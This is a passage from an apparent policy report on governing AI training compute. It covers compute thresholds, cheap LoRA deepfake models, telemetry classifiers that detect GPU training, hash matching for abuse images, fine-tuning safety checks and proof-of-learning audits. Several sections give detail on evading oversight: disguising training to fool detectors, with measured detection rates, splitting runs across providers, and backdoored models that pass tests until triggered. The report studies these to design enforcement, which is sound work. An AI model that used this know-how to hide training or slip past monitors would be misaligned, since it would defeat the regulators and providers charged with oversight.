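The conclusion hardly depends on the assumptions. Running a chip ten times as fast for ten hours would take 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than 1/250,000 of the EU threshold.

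The run also costs very little. Rental prices change often, but marketplaces charged well under a dollar an hour for suitable gaming cards in 2025. Even at a dollar an hour, the 15-minute run would cost 25 cents. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a leading model at around $100 million.

Lowering the threshold would not help. One H100 at full speed does 10¹⁷ operations in less than two minutes, so a threshold low enough to cover the LoRA would also cover practically everyone who rents a GPU.

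### Deepfakes on Demand

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how many people have made models this way. The researchers counted image models of real people that anyone could download. They began with Civitai, the model-sharing site that OctoML dropped as a customer in 2023. Using the site's data feed, they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024.

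They found 34,439 such models, with 14,908,183 downloads. Uploaders labelled 80% of them as LoRAs. The authors treat the tag as a sign that a model depicts an identifiable person, because nearly all the ones they looked at did, usually under the person's name. Not all the people were famous. More than a thousand models carried Instagram tags, and at least one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

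About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, while one had shared 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a good image model that was easy to fine-tune. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models of real people a month.

In a second count, the researchers took 15,349 versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion, another family of image models, from Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions to judge which models were meant to depict real people. About 2,080 were, and 96% of those depicted women.

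The evidence for how little it takes to make such a model is weaker. The abstract gives "as few as 20 images", 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. The number of images comes from uploaders' own notes and a guide on Civitai, while the time and memory come from online tutorials, including a YouTube video that advertised training in 15 minutes. The researchers did not train a model to check these figures, and the makers of some of the most popular models said they had used about 200 images. Still, by the calculation above, the conclusion would hold even if training actually took a hundred times longer.

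The study did not measure how many of the models were illegal, or even sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude" or "nsfw", but some may have hidden their purpose because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images. Their method also missed models that were kept private or traded in closed groups, where the researchers expected the worst material, including child sexual abuse images. The study does not record whether the makers rented or owned their GPUs. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so the same search today would give a different number.

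If each of the 34,439 models had taken 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, all of them together would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A customer could have trained the entire collection on one account and used less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model.

### What the thresholds were meant to catch

Size thresholds can identify very large training runs but not most models that break content rules. One exception could be a new video generator that a company trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and released without safeguards, which the EU's general-purpose rules would cover because of its size. But the EU's ban on nudification systems would apply to that model whatever its size.

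Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that they never meant them to cover small runs. The state laws address catastrophic risk, which KPMG says they define as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that produces fake nudes of a classmate does serious harm, but that harm falls outside this definition.

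Lawmakers also deliberately exempted people who fine-tune other companies' models. The state laws cover only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, so adding a LoRA to a frontier model doesn't make anyone a "frontier developer". The European Commission says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ or of 10²³, depending on the model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains this fallback for the larger models. Even a third of 10²³ is more than 300,000 times the LoRA's total compute.

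The reply is correct, so a threshold's failure to catch a nudification model is not a reason to abolish the threshold. But the reply does not help a provider that wants to keep such models off its machines. A customer barred by export law is a separate problem, because the American limit on those rentals is based on chip speed, not operations.

### Runs divided among providers

A developer could try to avoid a threshold by dividing one large run among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the banking offence of breaking up a large payment to avoid a report. They argue that it is probably detectable if each provider can classify its jobs and shares the results.

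In the first of their method's two steps, each provider sorts its customers' large jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training", based on the total number of operations, the computing speed, and how fast the machines can exchange data. A job that is high on all three measures is classed as training, and a job that is high on only one or two is classed as potentially training. The cut-off for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because the pieces of a divided run are smaller than the whole. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a cut-off of 10²⁴.

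The second step adds up the compute used by jobs that could belong together, including jobs that one customer runs one after another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total crosses the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, somebody inspects the customer. Disguising a job does not easily defeat this check, because adding irrelevant activity to make training look like something else does not reduce the number of operations the training needs.

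Seferis and Fist's argument depends heavily on the assumptions that fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run, that all of them check their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The first assumption is reasonable for a whole run, but more companies could host a piece of one. Customers could use shell companies to get around the identity checks. The reporting is mostly a proposal, and Seferis and Fist admit that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. They also assume that providers can recognise training from outside, which the next section examines.

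Better methods for training across distant sites could weaken the second step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that such methods increase the risk of compute structuring because the sites need to exchange much less data. Seferis and Fist reply that experiments had cut the traffic by a factor of about 500, but only with 32 GPUs and models of up to a billion parameters. For a leading model, they expect even the reduced traffic to be large and regular enough to notice. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently.

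They also concede that thresholds miss small fine-tunes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safety training, and the compute used would not reach a threshold even if every provider in the world shared its records.

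## Detecting that a GPU is being used for training

Compute thresholds apply to training, so a provider that wants to help enforce them has to know whether a customer is training a model or only running one. Workload classification means inferring this from hardware readings and billing records. In experiments in 2026, software did this with about 98% accuracy without access to anyone's code or data. This helps a provider check a large customer's account of its work, but it is little help in finding illegal fine-tuning, because almost all training is lawful and illegal training looks the same from outside.

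### What training does to the hardware

Running a finished model takes only a forward pass, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. Training on a page of text therefore takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it, and roughly three times the energy.

The provider can't apply this ratio directly because it doesn't know how many pages the customer is processing. A GPU serving a busy chatbot may draw as much power as one that is training, so how power draw changes over time is a better clue than the amount. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU and found that the weight update was the most recognisable part of training. During the update, the chip mostly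 moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly before the next batch begins. Inference has no backward pass or weight update, so it lacks this repeating cycle.

Training also uses more memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes when it runs with 16-bit numbers. A common way of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. The extra memory holds the corrections, a more precise copy of the weights and some running averages. LoRA needs these extras only for its small add-on file, so its memory use is much closer to that of inference and its update finishes sooner. The cheap fine-tunes people use to make illegal image generators are therefore among the harder kinds of training to recognise.

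Very large training runs are easier to detect. Heim and colleagues expect them to combine tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant use of those chips, regular patterns of traffic between machines, and little traffic to the internet. Using the same cluster to answer the public's questions would produce more internet traffic, because the company has to send the answers to users.

Graphics, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining differ from AI work mostly in overall levels of resource use, such as memory and power, and these differences are not always large. Ansari points out that a data centre's electricity meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modelling. As of April 2026, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

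### Building a classifier

A provider could write rules by hand, such as flagging any cluster that runs near full power for a week. Most researchers instead use machine learning. They run many jobs of known types, record the hardware readings, and fit a program that predicts the type from the readings. They then test it on recordings they held back.

The best-known early dataset came from a research computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs, with seven GPU readings covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power. They invited other researchers to use a one-minute sample from each job to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network it involved. Their best program was right 93% of the time on samples from the middle of a job.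 Most of their programs did worse on the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin the same way, by loading data.

Later work on this data reached 95% accuracy, which shows that different networks leave different patterns. That finding may be useful, but policy papers have made too much of the figure. Ansari presents it as accuracy in identifying AI training, although Tang and colleagues explain that all the labelled jobs were training jobs. A program fitted to those labels therefore had no examples of inference or graphics work to compare them with.

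Heim and colleagues had other doubts about applying such results to a commercial cloud. The researchers who produced the results mostly ran the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of machine, while real customers run a wider variety of jobs. Even a 5% error rate might be too high for a provider that has to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

### The largest test so far

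Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the idea on the question regulators care about, which is whether a GPU is training a model. They used readings that every recent Nvidia GPU already provides through its standard management software. Once a second, they recorded nine numbers for each GPU:

- how busy the processing cores were
- how busy the memory was
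- how much memory was in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the cores
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent over the link to the rest of the computer
- data received over that link

Collecting these does not measurably slow the customer's work. None of them contains any code, weights or training data.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video processing, mining and leaving the GPU idle. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the work.

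The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 summary numbers, called features, for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power draw and how much it varied. Others measure whether a reading repeats at regular intervals, which helps identify the cycle of training. The program that worked best was a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount, and then classifies the window as training or not.

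For practical use, they split the decision into two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference. It relies more on patterns over time and ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because these depend heavily on the chip and model. In a separate check on one type of H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups and compared how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. About 35% of the set-ups fell within the range typical of training, so judging from a single snapshot would often give the wrong answer.

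The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows (the false-positive rate). Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

These rates apply to individual half-minute windows, but a provider would need to judge whole jobs. A six-hour inference job contains 720 windows, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 22 of them would look like training. A provider that reacted to every flag would therefore investigate nearly everyone. It could instead wait until most of a job's windows looked like training, or require a higher score before flagging a window. The published figures don't show exactly how well such a rule would work, because mistakes probably cluster in particular kinds of job.

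The program was accurate on new hardware if it had been fitted to a range of other hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% whichever model they left out. When a program was fitted to a single consumer card and tested on data-centre chips, accuracy was often below 50%, which is no better than guessing. Programs fitted to one data-centre chip and tested on another stayed above 90%. A big provider owns several kinds of data-centre chip and can collect its own recordings, so the poor results from consumer cards matter mainly to someone building a detector cheaply at home.

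### When customers disguise their work

A customer who expects monitoring can try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and refitted the detection program after each round. The refitted program caught every kind of disguise included in its examples. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they also refitted it with one family left out at a time and then tested it on that family.

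Average accuracy on these unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the final round, in which the attacker could study how an earlier version of the program worked. That round produced the hardest cases, with detection rates of 43% to 87%. Fifteen of the 20 families stayed at 90% or above, and the program caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs.

The lowest detection rate, 43%, was for LoRA training. This fits the physical explanation, because there is less to conceal in a run that changes few weights. Detection is therefore weakest for runs that use the least computing. That is a minor problem for a treaty on giant models but a serious one for a provider looking for abusive fine-tunes.

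Disguising training slows it down, which burdens large developers most. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A 90-day run would therefore take between 125 and 293 days on the same chips, a delay that a leading developer might reject whatever the risk of detection. A 15-minute fine-tune would take between 21 and 49 minutes, which adds less than 60 cents to the bill at a dollar an hour.

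Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, especially on clusters in data centres. Their evidence supports this for the machines they used, which had at most eight GPUs each, but the models they trained had no more than 70 billion weights. They tested only Nvidia chips, so the results do not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's own AI chips. They also left out some common kinds of work, such as serving many users at once. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, and the extra network traffic probably makes such runs easier to recognise, though nobody has shown this in a comparable public test.

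### Can the provider trust the readings?

All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. The chip's readings reach the provider through software, and whoever controls that software could falsify them. A provider whose software runs underneath the customer's can trust the readings fairly well. A provider that rents out a bare machine may get no readings from inside the chip, or readings it has no reason to believe. Checking is harder still for a regulator when a company owns its data centre, because the company controls every layer. Rahman and Tajdari say that such monitoring would need tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings.

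An instrument outside the computer can detect training without relying on the computer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful information was in fairly slow changes in the current, so a cheaper instrument might work nearly as well.

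The difficulty is in installing and protecting the probes. A provider has access to its own machines, but an outside inspector needs permission to enter the building and some assurance that nobody will move the equipment afterwards. The experiment also used only one GPU. A data centre with 20,000 GPUs would need 20,000 probes, or a way of getting the same information from fewer probes placed further up the power supply.

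Another approach is to measure more of what happens inside the chip. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's performance profiler, a tool for finding slow code, to count operations and the data that the chip loads for each one. These counts narrow down how big the model can be. The method is meant to check whether a model is the size somebody says it is, for instance when a customer pays for answers from a large model and suspects that the company is using a cheaper one. According to the project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*), the main tests covered models that were already in use, so Wave is not a training detector.

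Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from this kind of profiling at 1,200% to 5,300%. An hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours, which rules out continuous use on paying customers' workloads. The slowdown matters less for a spot check, and some of Wave's tests needed the model to produce only two tokens. For monitoring thousands of machines all day, nine low-overhead readings are more practical than a detailed profile.

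### Ten thousand jobs

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a week, of which 4,000 are training jobs, and 4 of those are unlawful, say because the customers are training models to generate child abuse images. Suppose also that Rahman and Tajdari's rates for windows hold for whole jobs and that no customer disguises a job.

| Kind of job | Number of jobs | Share flagged | Jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
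| Lawful training | 3,996 | 98.9% | about 3,952 |
| Unlawful training | 4 | 98.9% | about 4 |
| Inference and other work | 6,000 | 3.06% | about 184 |
| Total | 10,000 | | about 4,140 |

About 96% of the jobs the classifier flagged are training, and it probably flagged all four of the unlawful ones. But only about one flagged job in a thousand is unlawful. If staff spent 20 minutes on each, checking the week's flags would take 1,380 hours, or the full working week of about 35 people.

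Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When the thing being looked for is rare, even a good test produces mostly false leads. A more accurate training detector would hardly help here. A perfect one would eliminate the 184 mistaken flags, but it would flag 4,000 jobs, of which 3,996 would be lawful and 4 unlawful. The odds that a flagged job was unlawful would still be one in a thousand.

The flag raises the chance that a given job is unlawful training from one in 2,500 to about one in 1,000, which is still far too low to justify suspending a customer or opening their files. The difficulty remains under different assumptions. Even if 40 of the training jobs were unlawful, an alarming amount of crime for one provider in a week, about 99% of the flagged jobs would still be lawful.

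Abusive fine-tunes are usually small, but so are student projects, company chatbots and models that draw people's pets, so a provider can't isolate the abusive ones by looking only at single GPUs that trained for less than a day. The nine readings don't depend on what the pictures show, so two LoRA runs with the same settings and the same number of images should look almost identical. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the data or the finished model, or receive a report from someone who has.

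### Checking a customer's declaration

Detection is much more useful when a customer has declared what it will use the GPUs for. If a company says it will use a cluster only to run finished models, evidence of training contradicts that declaration, even if the training is legal. The provider can then ask the company to explain without accusing it of a crime.

Heim and colleagues suggest a process of this kind for the most advanced models. It has four steps:

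1. The provider lists the types and sizes of cluster it offers that could train a leading model in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few kinds of machine.
2. It collects labelled readings from jobs that it runs or simulates on each of these clusters. Providers with similar hardware might pool their recordings.
3. It defines what training and other relevant work look like, either with simple limits or with a machine-learning program, and tests the definitions on the recordings.
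4. When a customer wants one of these clusters, or is already using one, the provider verifies who the customer is and asks for a declaration of what the cluster is for. Automated checks then compare the declaration with the readings, and staff follow up where the result is unclear.

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s and says it will use them to serve a chatbot. If the chips run at a constant rate day and night, exchange data in a regular cycle and send almost nothing to the internet, the provider has good reason to ask why. The company may have a simple explanation, such as a change of plan. If it was training a model, the provider can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran to estimate whether the run might have crossed a legal compute threshold.

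The process depends heavily on its first step, which removes nearly all customers before any classification. This keeps false alarms manageable and leaves most customers' work unmonitored. It also excludes anyone who rents a single GPU, so the process cannot catch a small illegal fine-tune run on one.

A newer method checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a program only to recordings of an imaginary operator's declared work, which was inference and idle time, with no examples of training. The program raised an alarm when it detected anything that differed enough from that work. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, usually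 within about three seconds.

The method produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At the same rate, a data centre with 20,000 GPUs would have about 2,270 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but a real system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone. Kimpson also tested only one small model, with 168 million weights. A real customer might run dozens of models and update them every month, and each update would change what normal activity looks like.

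The program's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. A less obvious mistake was to leave idle time out of the recordings that defined normal work but include it in those that set the alarm level. The program then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. An inspector can catch this mistake by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm goes off.

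### Enforcing a ban on training

Classification would also be valuable if governments banned all training above some size, as some proposed treaties would. Training itself would then be the violation, so a correct flag would identify a violator. Suppose 50 companies have clusters large enough to break the ban, all declare that they are only running models, and 3 are lying. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag four or five companies, including the three that were lying. Inspectors could visit all the flagged companies in a month. Companies breaking the ban would have strong reasons to disguise their training, so the true detection rate might be lower, but the disguise would also slow their training.

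Seferis and Fist's proposal for finding a large run split among several providers relies on the same ability, because each provider must first recognise its own piece. Distinguishing training from inference can also make compute estimates more accurate. If readings show that the machines spent three-quarters of their time on inference, the provider can cut its maximum estimate of training compute, calculated from the bill, to a quarter, which may put an honest customer safely below a threshold.

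Detecting training mostly does not help enforce export rules, because they depend on who the customer is and how many chips it has. A detector would not show whether a customer qualifies for the American rule's exception for commercial recommender systems, since companies train those too. The MIT results suggest that a program might learn to tell recommender systems from language models, but the MIT jobs included no recommender systems, and the customers had no reason to hide anything.

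## Finding out what a model is being trained to do

Telemetry can show a provider that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model will generate CSAM. The provider can learn more by comparing stored files with known illegal ones, by checking the data and the finished model when the provider runs the training itself, and by following up on reports from outsiders. Researchers are also working on ways for customers to prove what data they used in a training run. Most of these methods require either the customer's cooperation or access that a provider doesn't have when it rents out a plain GPU instance.

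### Matching files against known images

Hash matching lets a provider look for CSAM without having staff go through people's files. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Organisations such as the IWF and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images, keep lists of hashes of known illegal pictures. The provider calculates the hash of each stored file and checks it against the list, so it never needs a copy of the illegal pictures.

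A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays almost the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grey grid, 9 squares wide and 8 high, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Each row gives 8 comparisons, so the hash is 64 ones and zeros. The program counts how many of the 64 differ from a hash on the list and treats a small number, say five or fewer, as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and similar products are more elaborate, but they also look for near matches. A looser limit catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures with a similar pattern of light and dark.

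The hash lists are widely available. Google shares millions of hashes through NCMEC's database for other companies to use, and Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* guidance recommends perceptual hash matching for certain storage services. But companies differ in how much of their customers' private storage they check. The list below draws on the companies' own statements and on eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025), which summarises answers that Australia's online safety regulator required them to give.

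- Dropbox compares images and videos with several lists of known material.
- Amazon Photos compares uploaded pictures and has people verify the matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, according to Amazon.
- Google Drive is not among the services that eSafety lists as lacking hash matching. Google also used software to look for new abuse images there, but only after flagging an account as suspicious.
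- Microsoft checked OneDrive files when a customer shared them, but not while they were merely stored.
- Apple did not use hash matching on images in iCloud.

All of these are consumer products. On a rented GPU instance, scanning the disk is normally up to the customer. Amazon offers businesses Safer, the matching software it uses for Amazon Photos, through AWS's online marketplace so that they can check their own services. Amazon's transparency report describes no routine scanning of AWS customers' disks, and the limits in AWS's contract on reading customers' content suggest that there is none.

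Hash matching also can't find a picture that nobody has reported before. Of the 28 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2024, 44% were new or unique, according to eSafety. The method doesn't work on encrypted files either, and it can't detect a nudification model being trained on someone's holiday photographs, because those photographs aren't on any list.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon carried out the largest known search for CSAM in AI training data. It scanned billions of items from the public web that it was considering using to train its own models. The search did not involve cloud customers. Amazon removed 1,098,047 suspected images and videos and reported them to NCMEC, as American companies must when they find apparent CSAM.

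The number caused alarm when Bloomberg reported on it in January 2026. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports in all of 2024. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story. In March, NCMEC complained in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) that the reports contained no actionable information. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable.

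After people reviewed the material, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that 99.60% of the detections were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 reports as CSAM, retracted the other 1,093,671, and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material where it had them.

This is another base-rate problem, and it doesn't mean the scanner was wrong about most pictures. Amazon has said only that it scanned "billions" of items, but if the total was two billion, the scanner flagged about one innocent item in 1,800. Amazon also set the scanner to over-report so that it would miss less, according to NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material*, and says it has since reduced the false alarms substantially.

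A provider that ran the 2025 scanner over customers' training data could expect about 250 false matches for each true one, if the data resembled Amazon's. Amazon could discard doubtful pictures from its own collection, but a false match could lead to a cloud customer losing an account and facing a police inquiry, so someone would have to look at the matches first. But a report about a customer would be more useful to the police than most of Amazon's were, because the provider would know whose account held the file.

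Other companies have found CSAM in training data. NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of it in 2025, not counting Amazon's. A bulk collection like LAION-5B can include illegal pictures by accident, so these reports do not show that anyone was trying to build an abuse-image generator.

### Screening in managed fine-tuning

In managed fine-tuning, the provider can see both the training data and the finished model, and some companies check both automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the company's most advanced models for fine-tuning, describes both checks. Before training starts, software scans the customer's file for violent, sexual and hateful material and for content about self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

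After training, Microsoft tests the model by simulating a conversation with it. If too many answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model. The customer can't adjust the limits for either check. Microsoft's system runs both checks automatically in a private workspace and keeps only the verdict on the finished model.

OpenAI tests the models that customers fine-tune through its service in 13 categories, including sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company blocks a model that fails in any of them. But OpenAI is closing the service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule. Some of them will probably fine-tune open-weight models on rented GPUs instead, where no one runs such tests unless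 the customer does.

AWS's equivalent product is Bedrock, a service for using and customising AI models from several developers. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page stated that its harmful-content checks might cover fine-tuned models, and that customers could still have to pay for a fine-tuning job that failed an automated test. The October 2026 version no longer mentions fine-tuning jobs. It states that Bedrock looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers submit or models produce. It also states that AWS may block a request and store, review and report the image, whereas the April version had ruled out any human review.

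These checks sometimes stop legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) complained on a Microsoft forum that the software had rejected a training file because of 70 violent examples. Ayala's organisation said it needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already given the organisation approval to change the filters on finished models, but that approval did not cover the training file. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed, with the same settings. The reply on the forum was that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

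A determined customer may also get past both checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a harmful dataset can look completely innocent, and that a model can behave well in tests until it receives a trigger that only its maker knows. The checks are probably better at catching careless customers than skilled ones. Skilled customers can also avoid the checks by renting a plain GPU instance.

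### Reports from outside

Outsiders can tell a provider about material it does not look for or cannot see. Hotlines such as those run by NCMEC and the IWF take reports from the public, and the IWF also searches the web. According to AWS's guide for customers, IWF analysts assess each item and send takedown notices to the companies hosting it.

These notices are few but mostly accurate. Hotlines sent Amazon 676 in 2025, concerning 208 accounts. Amazon found that 595 of the notices, or 88%, involved CSAM, and it took an average of 1.22 days to act. In 2024, it confirmed 391 of 752, or 52%. Both rates are far higher than the 0.4% from its automatic scan of the web, because a person had usually looked at the reported material before Amazon heard about it.

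In 2025, AWS customers who were the subject of a notice dealt with the problem without further intervention 91% of the time. Leaving the problem to the customer makes sense if the customer is a company whose users have uploaded something illegal, but passing the notice on to a customer who is making the material would only warn them.

Outsiders usually report a model too late to stop its training, because they see it only after its maker shares it, or see only the pictures it generates. A woman who finds fake nudes of herself online can report the website, but the pictures seldom show which company's GPU trained the model. Police have a better chance of identifying the company if they seize the model maker's computer and find receipts for a cloud account. Journalists need a source, such as the OctoML employees whose messages about Civitai's images reached 404 Media.

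Insiders are most useful for very large training runs. A run on 20,000 GPUs needs engineers, managers and suppliers, any of whom might report a violation, while a person who makes a LoRA file alone has no colleagues to report them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models.

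### Replaying part of a run

A customer could also be asked to prove what data it used. Modern proposals for this build on a method called proof of learning, in which the trainer saves a copy of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks a saved copy, repeats the training from there on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next copy. The match need not be exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

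In 2023 Yonadav Shavit turned this into a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. In the scheme, as Ansari summarises it, software built into the chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights and stores or sends off a hash of it. The developer keeps the full record of the run. Inspectors later take the logs from a sample of chips and check that the hashes match the record. If a developer had trained a secret model, some of its chips would have logged hashes that didn't match anything it had declared.

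Replaying a sample is much cheaper than repeating the whole run, but it can miss small violations. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of the weights at equal intervals, and an inspector replays 20 of the 1,000 stretches between them, chosen at random. The inspection takes about 2% of the original computing. If the developer lied about the data in 100 of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one lie is:

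1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the developer lied about only one stretch, the chance falls to 2%. This method suits a treaty on giant models better than a search for a few hundred illegal pictures in a large dataset.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, focuses on checking the data. Its method relies on a model being slightly better at predicting examples it has just trained on than similar ones it has not seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. An inspector can test two successive copies of the weights on the data that the developer says it used between them. If the later copy shows no sign of having memorised that data, the developer probably used something else. The test requires only running the model, which takes less computation than repeating the training. It is better at confirming that the declared data went into the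 model than at showing that nothing else did.

Both methods require the inspector to see the data and weights, which developers regard as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets someone check a claim without learning the information behind it, would avoid this, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. Shavit suggested a neutral computing cluster, trusted by both sides, where the inspector could replay the work. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" between rival countries. Two companies might manage it more easily.

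### Hiding the work from the provider

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the provider from reading the customer's memory. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that the provider's hypervisor never holds. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

The customer needs to know that the protection is real before sending any data, so the hardware provides attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine loaded when it started. The hardware signs the statement with a secret key that ultimately depends on the chip's manufacturer, so the customer can check it without trusting the provider. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this extends to AI chips. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its connection to the main processor, and releases the session keys only after the attestation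 checks succeed. On a machine with several Blackwell GPUs, the links between them are also encrypted.

Customers have good reasons to want this. A hospital may want to fine-tune a model on patient records that it must not reveal to a cloud provider, and an AI developer may fear that a hacker or a dishonest employee of the provider will steal its weights. The customer still has to rely on the provider to guard the machines against physical attack, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

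Confidential computing protects someone making an abuse-image generator as well as it protects any other customer. A provider can't scan memory that it can't decrypt, even if it has a warrant or a strong suspicion. It still has billing records and power readings taken outside the machine, and it can still switch the machine off. Providers don't normally look inside ordinary GPU instances, so confidential computing mainly removes the option of looking in exceptional cases.

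### Using the same hardware to certify a run

Attestation can also give a regulator or provider evidence about the customer's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY in which keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the starting software, and another key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can use the signatures to confirm that the logs describe what ran. The auditor still has to read the logs and decide whether the work was allowed.

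Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a working system that does not require the developer to reveal its data. It runs on an Intel processor with confidential computing and an Nvidia H100, and can certify several kinds of work, including fine-tuning. For a training job it works roughly as follows:

1. The protected virtual machine loads the measuring software, which the hardware can later identify.
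2. The software calculates a hash of each training record as it reads it, because somebody could have altered the files on the disk outside.
3. The processor and GPU train the model, and the GPU supplies its own signed report that it is in confidential mode.
4. The software combines the hashes of the data, the task and the finished model, and the processor signs the result.
5. A regulator or customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values from an authority it trusts.

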